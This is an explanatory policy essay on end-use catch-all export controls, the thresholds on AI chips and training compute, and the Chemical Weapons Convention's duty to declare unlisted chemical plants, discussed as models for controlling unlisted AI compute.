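# End-use catch-all export controls as a model for covering unlisted AI compute

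## Control lists and the clauses that reach unlisted goods

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence, called an authorisation in the EU, before sending certain goods, software or technical know-how abroad. Most of these laws work from a control list, an official catalogue of items defined by technical parameters. Exporters need a licence for listed items, at least for some destinations, and can normally ship unlisted items without one. A catch-all clause requires a licence for unlisted items because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with them. Governments wrote the first such clauses to keep ordinary industrial goods out of weapons programmes, and some now face a comparable problem with the computing power used to train AI models.

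### Dual-use goods, licences and re-exports

These goods are mostly dual-use, meaning that they have both civil and military uses. A machine tool that cuts turbine blades for an airliner can also cut parts for a missile. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the current EU list ranges from nuclear materials and lasers to computers, telecommunications and marine equipment. Dual-use items include software and technology as well as physical goods.

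In the EU, an individual licence lets one exporter supply one end-user, a global licence covers several countries and end-users, and a general authorisation lets exporters who meet its conditions ship to certain destinations, including Japan and Canada. In *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech for the US Commerce Department, Nilsson (2000) listed what American officials weigh when deciding on a licence: whether the item suits the stated use, how likely the buyer is to divert it, what it could add to a weapons programme, and the past record of both applicant and end-user.

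Export controls often still apply after the first sale. In US law, a re-export is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, and it can need a US licence even if no American takes part. *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994), the first common EU regime for dual-use goods, used the term more narrowly, for foreign goods that enter the Community and then leave it. In both cases the concern is diversion, since a buyer in a harmless country may only be forwarding the goods elsewhere.

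During the Cold War, states controlled exports to deny military help to the Soviet bloc. The United States restricted virtually all trade with communist countries under the Export Control Act of 1949, according to the consulting firm International Business-Government Counsellors. Later, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons became a main concern. Controls also lose exporters business, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* describes the balance between security and competitiveness as controversial for decades. A supplier country that acts alone tends to lose the order to a foreign competitor without stopping the buyer, so supplier states agree on common lists through four informal groups: the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers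 Group, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and other dual-use goods.

Control lists cover only a small share of trade. By Nilsson's account, more than 95 percent of US exports in 2000 were items that the export rules covered in principle but the control list did not include. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in the year before the speech. This system suits exporters, because a data sheet is usually enough to settle whether a product needs a licence, but a weapons programme's purchasing office can use the same data sheet to order a model just below the control threshold.

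### One unlisted pump

Suppose a manufacturer receives an order for a pump from a chemical plant abroad. Control lists define equipment for handling dangerous chemicals by technical parameters, which governments keep adjusting. A notice in the Federal Register (1994) revised the US entry for such equipment, largely to refine those parameters. This pump falls just outside them, but it can still move the ingredients of a nerve agent, though it may corrode sooner than a listed model.

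A catch-all clause has four parts: the item, the forbidden use or user, what the supplier knows, and the resulting duty. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) contain a model text with all four. It covers any "non-listed" item, which includes the pump. The forbidden use is any use in connection with chemical or biological weapons activities, even of only part of the shipment. (Other clauses name a forbidden user instead, and then any sale to that company or ministry needs a licence.) The manufacturer's duty depends on the source of its knowledge. If the authorities have informed it that the pump may be intended for such a use, it must obtain a licence. If the manufacturer is itself aware that the pump is intended for such a use, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

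If the manufacturer suspects nothing and has been told nothing, the model text allows it to export the pump without a licence, even if the plant makes sarin. If an intelligence service learns what the plant does, the government can notify the manufacturer (in US practice, with an "is-informed" letter), and the sale then needs a licence. The government can act on a possibility ("may be intended"), but the manufacturer's own duty begins only when it is aware of the intended use.

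Much of the difficulty arises when an exporter suspects a weapons use but does not know of one. Nilsson's example of a warning sign was a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. The Wassenaar states' *List of Advisory Questions for Industry* includes signs that could apply to the pump, such as a customer who declines routine installation, offers full payment in advance or wants delivery to a site under strict security. Legal systems differ on what such signs trigger. The 1994 EU regulation let each member state choose whether an exporter with "grounds for suspecting" a weapons use had to report it. US rules treat reason to believe as a form of knowledge and require a licence application straight away. The same doubts about the pump could therefore lead to a licence application in the United States, a report to the authorities in one EU country and no legal duty in a neighbouring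 one.

Two other kinds of rule can look like a catch-all. One is an end-use condition on a listed good. If the pump had matched the list, officials would still have asked about its end use before granting the licence. The other is a declaration duty like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires certain unlisted plants to be declared if their output exceeds a given level, whatever anyone knows or intends.

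### From Iraq's shopping to Resolution 1540

The United States had a catch-all for nuclear end uses from the early 1980s, according to Nilsson. Iraq's weapons procurement led to its expansion. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a report by the UN inspectors for Iraq, counted more than 200 foreign suppliers of major technology, equipment and materials to the country's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. Until the mid-1980s, no international controls applied to dual-use goods of these kinds. Foreign contractors designed most of the chemical weapons plants, though not as weapons plants, and Iraq imported about 95 percent of the precursor chemicals.

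The nuclear side was similar. The IAEA's *Communication of 10 May 2005 received from the Government of Sweden* (2005), a history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group written by the group itself, explains that Iraq put much of its effort into buying dual-use items outside the group's guidelines and then using them to build the specialised nuclear equipment that the guidelines covered. In 1992 the group responded with a second set of guidelines, which included a list of dual-use items.

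Gaps in control lists explain only part of how Iraq obtained goods for its weapons programmes. UNMOVIC found that controls on listed goods in the later 1980s left the chemical programme short of precursors and stopped the biological programme from buying fermentation equipment for a dedicated plant. But some listed goods reached Iraq under government licences. The Wisconsin Project, an arms control research group, examined 771 US licences for $1.5 billion of dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, and found that the buyers included entities that US intelligence officials knew to be working on nuclear weapons and missiles.

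The inspectors' findings also show a weakness in catch-all clauses. Iraq used brokers, false end-user certificates and respectable fronts, such as its state organisation for oil refineries, to obtain more than 1,000 tons of precursor chemicals. Some suppliers knew where their goods were going, but in "many cases" they did not, according to *Iraq's Procurement Activities* by UNMOVIC, the later inspection body. A clause that depends on the supplier's knowledge does not stop a sale by an honest supplier whom the buyer has deceived, unless a government finds out in time and tells the supplier. The biological programme took much of its equipment from Iraqi facilities that had acquired it earlier for legitimate purposes, so in those cases there may have been no weapons use to know about at the time of sale.

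The United States adopted a wider clause in the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI), which the Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* dates to December 13, 1990. The White House announcement extended the licence requirement that already existed for nuclear weapons to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. It added worldwide controls on 50 chemicals and penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped such weapons programmes. The initiative also included an end-user control. The Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* quotes a licence requirement for any goods going to a publicly listed entity "engaged in activities of proliferation concern". In the same announcement, the White House disclosed that President Bush had approved several exports of high-performance computers to Brazil, India and China, subject to safeguards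 meant to keep the machines in civilian use. The Wisconsin Project objected that the Brazilian buyer had a history of helping Iraq with long-range missiles.

The implementing rules followed in March 1991. The White House (1991) said they applied to exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a foreign missile, chemical or biological weapon programme. Nilsson traced the "are informed" condition to complaints from exporters that they could not tell which buyers worried the government. EPCI's restrictions on US persons matter for services because they cover those persons' own support for weapons work, and they apply to items of any origin.

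The EU followed with a catch-all clause in its 1994 regulation, which applied from July 1995. Article 4 required a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities had informed the exporter of a possible nuclear, chemical, biological or missile use. If the exporter was aware of such a use, it had to notify the authorities. Article 5 let member states add their own controls on unlisted goods, provided they told the other member states. The Australia Group's model text follows Article 4 almost phrase for phrase.

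The supplier groups were slower to adopt catch-alls. In June 2002 the Australia Group's *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons* announced that the group was the first of them to include one in its public guidelines. At the same meeting the group lowered the volume threshold for fermenters on its control list from 100 litres to 20. It therefore tightened the control on a listed item while also adopting a clause to cover unlisted ones.

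Anthony and Bauer (2004), in *Transfer controls and destruction programmes*, explain why a control list was not enough on its own. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime had begun to worry about small unmanned aircraft, whose parts (fibreglass, satellite navigation, small turbofan engines) were widely available. Controlling these parts by technical specification would have required licences for a large share of civil aerospace goods. In September 2003 the members therefore agreed that each of them should have a legal basis to stop unlisted items bound for missile programmes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had discussed a catch-all that May without reaching consensus, although most countries already had one in national law.

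In December 2003 the Wassenaar states accepted a proposal that had failed in 1999. The *Statement of Understanding on Control of Non-Listed Dual-Use Items* (2003) extended catch-all controls beyond weapons of mass destruction to ordinary military use, but only for destinations under an arms embargo. It suggests a narrow definition of "military end-use", which is use together with an item on the country's military list, but lets each state write its own.

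The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* binds every state, unlike the supplier groups' texts, but it requires less. States must keep "appropriate effective" export controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and establish "end-user controls". The resolution defines related materials as those covered by treaties and multilateral arrangements or included on national lists. The WTO adds that it prescribes no particular list. On the most natural reading, then, the resolution does not cover the unlisted pump, and catch-all clauses still depend on national and EU law, backed by the supplier groups' political commitments.

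### Chips, data centres, rental and training

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. US rules measure a chip's computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000. A chip that scores below the cut-off in a list entry falls outside that entry but can still do useful work.

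A data centre is a building full of servers containing such chips. Fast network links let thousands of chips work on one problem as if they were one machine. Power and cooling limit how many chips the building can hold, so the industry states its size in megawatts. An inspector outside the building can estimate its computing capacity much more easily than they can tell what it is computing.

Many users of AI chips don't own any. They rent time on a cloud provider's hardware (infrastructure as a service), sending programs and data over the internet and getting results back. Export law developed around things that cross borders, as the pump had to, but this remote access lets a customer on another continent use chips that stay where they are.

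Training turns a blank network into a working model. The computer runs through a large body of text or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, a little at each step. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips of the kind described above, running at 40 percent of their peak, would finish in about 17 days, and a thousand would finish in under six months. Frontier training means runs at or near the largest scale of their time.

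Regulators have already tried something close to using a clause like the one for the pump to cover computing power that no list names. In May 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs US dual-use controls, issued guidance that A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* (2025) summarises. A supplier might need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre company, even one outside the United States, if the supplier knew that the company would use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. US persons could also need a licence to support such training. The guidance drew on the catch-all part of the US rules, but it mainly concerned advanced chips of a sort the US list already names, so it is a weaker precedent for unlisted compute than it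 first appears.

Unlisted compute fits the four parts of the pump clause unevenly. An unlisted chip is an item, but renting time on one may not count as an export. Training a large model is not a weapons use, so BIS had to connect the two by finding that access to advanced chips for training could enable one. A cloud provider may know even less about a customer's purpose than the pump-maker knew about the plant. Governments would not need to resolve these problems if they could set the right thresholds in a list, so the case for a catch-all depends first on how well fixed thresholds for chips and training runs hold up.

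## How AI training escapes fixed thresholds

Regulators can set numerical limits on AI computing per chip, per cluster or per training run. A per-chip threshold applies to the speed of a single processor, and US export controls mainly use this kind. A per-cluster threshold applies to the combined speed of the machines at one site. A per-run threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train one model, regardless of how many chips are used or where they are located. A developer can stay under one of these limits and still exceed the others. For example, a hundred thousand slow chips could each fall below a per-chip threshold but together train a model far above a per-run threshold.

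### What the US chip entry measures

The US control list includes AI chips under the number 3A090. The first version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for China if a chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. Because the entry required both conditions, a manufacturer could take a chip out of it by bringing either figure below its threshold.

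The name TPP and its exact formula come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The 2 in the TPP formula follows the convention on data sheets, which count the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest score. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 multiplied by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,824.

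The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.) The H100 has about 814 square millimetres and therefore a density of about 19. The entry combines the two measures in two tiers:

| Tier | A chip falls in it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more |
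| 3A090.b | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send lower-tier data-centre chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and met certain conditions.

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total computing power. If a manufacturer split the H100 design into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be about 19, so it would stay in the upper tier. If the manufacturer split the design into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall outside the entry, because the density test applies only from a TPP of 1,600. The entry also leaves out chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming processors,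 unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

### From the A800 to the H200

Nvidia responded to each version of the entry by building a chip that stayed below its thresholds. The figures below come from published specifications, with TPP and performance density calculated using the 2023 formula.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
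|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19 | 300 to 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 |

The October 2022 entry covered the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists link speeds of 400 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 300 for the H800. Other published figures for the H800 are nearer 400, which is also under the limit. Slower links make a large cluster less efficient, but engineers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

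In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the entry and relied on TPP and density. BIS explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 entry with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and the H800 both exceed a TPP of 4,800, and Caixin Global's timeline (2025) lists them among the chips the new rule restricted. CSIS reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The A800 and the H800 were on the market for about a year before the rule restricted them.

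Nvidia took the opposite approach with its next chip for China, the H20. It kept the H100's fast links, which the 2022 limit would have barred on a powerful chip, and cut the arithmetic speed by 85 percent. The resulting TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 line, and the density of 2.9 is just below the 3.2 that would have put the chip in the lower tier. The H20 also has more memory bandwidth than the H100, because neither version of the test measured it.

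The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by using an is-informed letter instead of a new threshold. Three months later it said it would approve licences for the chip, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this in January. An H200 still needs a licence for China, but officials now decide case by case instead of presuming denial if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.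 AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as another eligible chip, has a TPP of about 20,900. Manufacturers had designed earlier chips to fall just below BIS's threshold, but this time BIS set the threshold just above chips that already existed.

Several conditions in the 2026 rule address problems that earlier limits left open. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer gains nothing by designing a new one for the Chinese market with a TPP just under 21,000. A US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, which limits quantity as well as performance. The easier review covers only direct exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for re-exports. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that a 25 percent tariff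 took effect alongside the rule and applies to these chips because they pass through the United States on the way from foreign factories. All these conditions apply only to listed chips, so they do not cover chips below the entry's thresholds.

### Limits on clusters and training runs

The US rules have had a cluster threshold since 2022 in their definition of a "supercomputer". KPMG quotes the definition as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) BIS uses the definition in an end-use control on supercomputers in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is not high by AI standards, since an H20 does about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second and about 4,500 of them in one large room would qualify.

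The definition also fits AI training poorly because it measures 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, while most training runs on 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and because an operator can avoid it by spreading machines over a larger space. It is also hard for a supplier to apply. One company, in comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised in 2023, pointed out that the operator of a Chinese installation below the threshold could quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers. The company called this a "moving target", meaning that a signed end-use statement might later become untrue. In November 2026 BIS added a different cluster measure, 12,000,000 TPP in total, for data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries.

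The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks.

The United States has used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that size, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. BIS used the same figure in the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models above 10²⁶ operations to many countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not remove the control on weights until November 19, 2026,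 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is in force. Both federal uses of 10²⁶ have ended, but California still uses the figure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. Neither the EU nor the California threshold triggers an export licence requirement. The duties they impose are closer to the declaration duties of the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the pump clause.

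### 10²⁶ FLOP on listed and unlisted chips

To calculate how much a per-chip limit hinders a large training run, suppose that a developer wants to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days and that its chips average 40 percent of their peak speed.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster must sustain about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, its peak speed must be about 2.9 × 10¹⁹. That takes about 29,000 H100s, at 989 trillion operations per second each, or about 196,000 H20s, at 148 trillion each. A manufacturer could also build a chip with a TPP just under 1,600, which would fall outside 3A090 at any density. Each chip would do just under 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the developer would need about 290,000 of them.

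The H20 cluster needs 6.7 times as many chips as the H100 cluster. Since an H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, the chips alone would draw about 78 megawatts instead of 20. This would be expensive, but a large company or a state could afford it. There were also enough chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s to China that year. A developer with more time needs fewer H20s, about 54,000 for a year-long run.

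The estimate assumes that both clusters reach the same utilisation, which may overstate the H20s' performance, because more chips mean more failures and more traffic between machines. But the H20 has as fast a link as the H100 and far less computing power to keep supplied with data, so it may well run closer to its peak. Even at 30 percent utilisation, 261,000 H20s would finish on time.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has trained a strong model on chips built to fit under a US limit. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a run on 2,048 H800s that took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about two months. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet DeepSeek's tests put the model close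 to the leading closed models of the time. It was no longer legal to export the H800 to China by then, but a new threshold does not affect chips that buyers already have.

### When a smaller run is enough

The V3 run used little compute for the quality of the model it produced, which points to a difficulty with per-run thresholds in particular. They use total operations to approximate what a model can do, and that relation shifts as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models built between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years.

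*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a later paper by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), suggests that the gain depends heavily on size. They tested the main innovations of the period separately and found that most of the improvement came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Progress for small models was much slower than the earlier estimate implied. If that holds, a fixed threshold becomes outdated more slowly for small developers than the eight-month figure suggests, though it still becomes outdated for large ones.

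Reinforcement learning also weakens per-run thresholds. In this stage, a developer has a trained model attempt problems and adjusts it towards the answers that score well. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that this stage took about 147,000 H800-hours for its reasoning model R1, roughly 5 percent of what the underlying V3 model had taken. This small addition to the count produced a large gain in mathematics and programming. Some developers have since used far more compute for this stage, and xAI said in 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at a scale comparable to its initial training. A threshold can cover this compute by counting all stages together, as California's does. But much of the work is generating answers, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication, so reinforcement learning also makes it easier to stay below a cluster limit.

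A newer AI model does not always take more compute to train. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into later training stages. Epoch expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more training compute again.

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing model of 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Forcing the model to continue reasoning when it would have stopped then raised its score on a difficult American mathematics contest from 50 to 57 percent. No training threshold counts this extra computation. TPP is also a weaker measure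 of chips for this kind of work, because generating text requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory, and memory bandwidth is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. BIS included a bandwidth limit in its January 2026 rule, but only to decide which listed chips get the easier review.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, probably weakens per-run thresholds the most. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large reasoning model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the developer went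 through them twice, the fine-tuning would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. That total excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead.

Training across several sites mainly affects cluster thresholds. Prime Intellect, a start-up, reported in 2025 that it had trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on computers scattered around the world. That was a small run, and ordinary internet connections are still a poor substitute for a data centre's network, but large companies can build better connections. Epoch AI concluded in the same year that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites with dedicated fibre links. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 BIS rule counts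 "linked data centers" as one, so BIS evidently takes the possibility seriously. Spreading a run across sites does not change its total operations, so a per-run threshold is not affected in principle, although an inspector would have to add up the work done at several sites.

### Why governments keep using thresholds

Still, a fixed number has practical advantages over a knowledge-based clause. Exporters can determine a chip's status from its data sheet, as they can for other listed goods, and a laboratory can check the answer. Nobody has to guess what a buyer intends. Officials can process applications quickly and prove a violation without evidence of anyone's state of mind. But a numerical rule can still be hard to understand. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculation the following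 year.

Governments can also update thresholds, as they have for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an old measure of computer speed with a new one after the Wassenaar states had agreed on it. The chip rules have changed faster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, notes that BIS issued its main 2022 and 2023 rules so that it could enforce them before the public had finished commenting, partly to prevent stockpiling. The Diffusion Rule's threshold would partly have adjusted itself, because the rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, even above 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities warrant it.

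A threshold may still be worth having even if buyers can evade it by spending more. A competitor that needs 6.7 times as many chips and nearly four times the power pays more and probably finishes later, which is a partial success if the aim is to slow a rival down. This argument is reasonably strong for large initial training runs, which are limited mainly by arithmetic speed. It is weaker for reinforcement learning and for running finished models, where the H20's disadvantage is much smaller.

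Updating the thresholds has limits too. Each revision of 3A090 came after the chips it was aimed at had been on sale for months, and the H800s in DeepSeek's cluster remained useful long afterwards. BIS also cannot keep lowering the thresholds. In 2023 it exempted most chips outside data centres because it did not want the entry to cover more and more of them as ordinary products became faster, and a much lower TPP limit would create the same problem for ordinary servers. A large training run depends on how many chips one developer brings together, which cannot be read from a chip's data sheet. The 50 percent cap of January 2026 does limit quantity, but it applies to a product's total sales to China and Macau, not to any one buyer's stock.

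## The chemical weapons treaty's duty to declare unlisted plants

Regulators could require operators to report how much computing power a developer has gathered in one place. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, already has a similar rule for chemical plants. Members must declare factories that make more than a set amount of organic chemicals. This declaration-based catch-all applies even if no list names the products and nobody suspects the owner of anything. The treaty's ban on chemical weapons is much broader, since it depends on purpose and applies to any quantity.

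### A ban that depends on purpose

The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Any toxic chemical, or precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The type and quantity must also suit the purpose, so a laboratory that tests gas masks may hold a small amount of nerve agent but not several tonnes. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

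In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. They wrote to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists, and chemists have made it lawfully since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the treaty still applies, because any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people. The Director-General added that epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

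Like the catch-all clause for the pump, the criterion depends on intended use and needs no list, but it forbids the activity instead of requiring a licence. Inspectors also have little evidence for applying it, because they cannot see a chemist's intentions by walking through a factory. The treaty therefore bases its routine monitoring on lists, called schedules, and on production volumes.

The OPCW's background paper for the UN, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), describes the treaty's three schedules of chemicals. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as VX and ricin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that can go into weapons but also have some legitimate uses, though industry does not make them in large quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both mustard gas and ink. Schedule 3 contains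 chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War and now used to make plastics. Under the guidelines in the *Annexure on Chemicals*, an Indian edition of the treaty's annex, a chemical can qualify for Schedule 3 because of its history as a weapon, its toxicity or its importance in making chemicals on the other two schedules.

A factory that handles none of the chemicals on the treaty's three schedules can still have the reactors, pipework and staff to make a nerve agent. The UK government (2016) says in its guidance for industry that plants making unscheduled organic chemicals are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex covers these plants as "other chemical production facilities".

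### How Part IX works

Part IX applies to discrete organic chemicals, roughly meaning carbon compounds that have their own name and formula. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives two limits for production in the previous calendar year:

- A site must appear in the declaration if it made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in total.
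- A site must also appear if any plant on it made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The treaty calls these PSF-chemicals, after the elements' symbols.

The second limit is lower because these elements occur in many chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulphur, and mustard gas contains sulphur.

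The 200-tonne limit applies to the site's total production, while the 30-tonne limit applies to one chemical in one plant. A site could make 29 tonnes each of five PSF-chemicals, or 145 tonnes altogether, and stay below both. Only production by synthesis counts, so a company that only buys, stores or blends chemicals has nothing to declare under Part IX, and the same is true for the owner of a large plant that stood idle all year. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt, which excludes most oil refineries.

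If the chemical plant that ordered the pump made 250 tonnes of unscheduled solvents last year, its country would have to declare it. This duty would apply regardless of what the pump-maker knew or whether the plant was honest about what it does with the solvents.

The declaration is short and gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants, and a production range. For ordinary organic chemicals the ranges are under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and more than 10,000 tonnes. PSF-plants have an extra range for production under 200 tonnes. Governments do not have to name individual products or customers. They submit a first list within 30 days of joining the treaty and update it each year by the end of March. Other member states can get the lists on request.

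The treaty places this duty on governments, which need national laws to collect the information. In the UK, for example, the government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says the law obliges companies, universities and individuals working with certain toxic chemicals to provide information and admit inspectors. The responsible office contacts about 350 organisations a year. Only certain very toxic chemicals require a licence, so the owner of an ordinary solvent plant reports its production without needing one.

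Inspectors can visit every site on the list except those included only because they have PSF-plants making 200 tonnes or less. Software selects sites at random, weighted by geographical balance, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from member states. India's National Authority, which handles these visits there, receives at least 24 hours' notice for a Schedule 1 facility, 48 for Schedule 2, and 120 for Schedule 3 and unlisted plants. A visit to an unlisted plant lasts up to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

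During those 24 hours, inspectors check that the site matches its declaration and, in particular, that it is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. They may take samples, but they need the host government's agreement to see records and must negotiate access to other parts of the site. No site can receive more than two of these visits a year.

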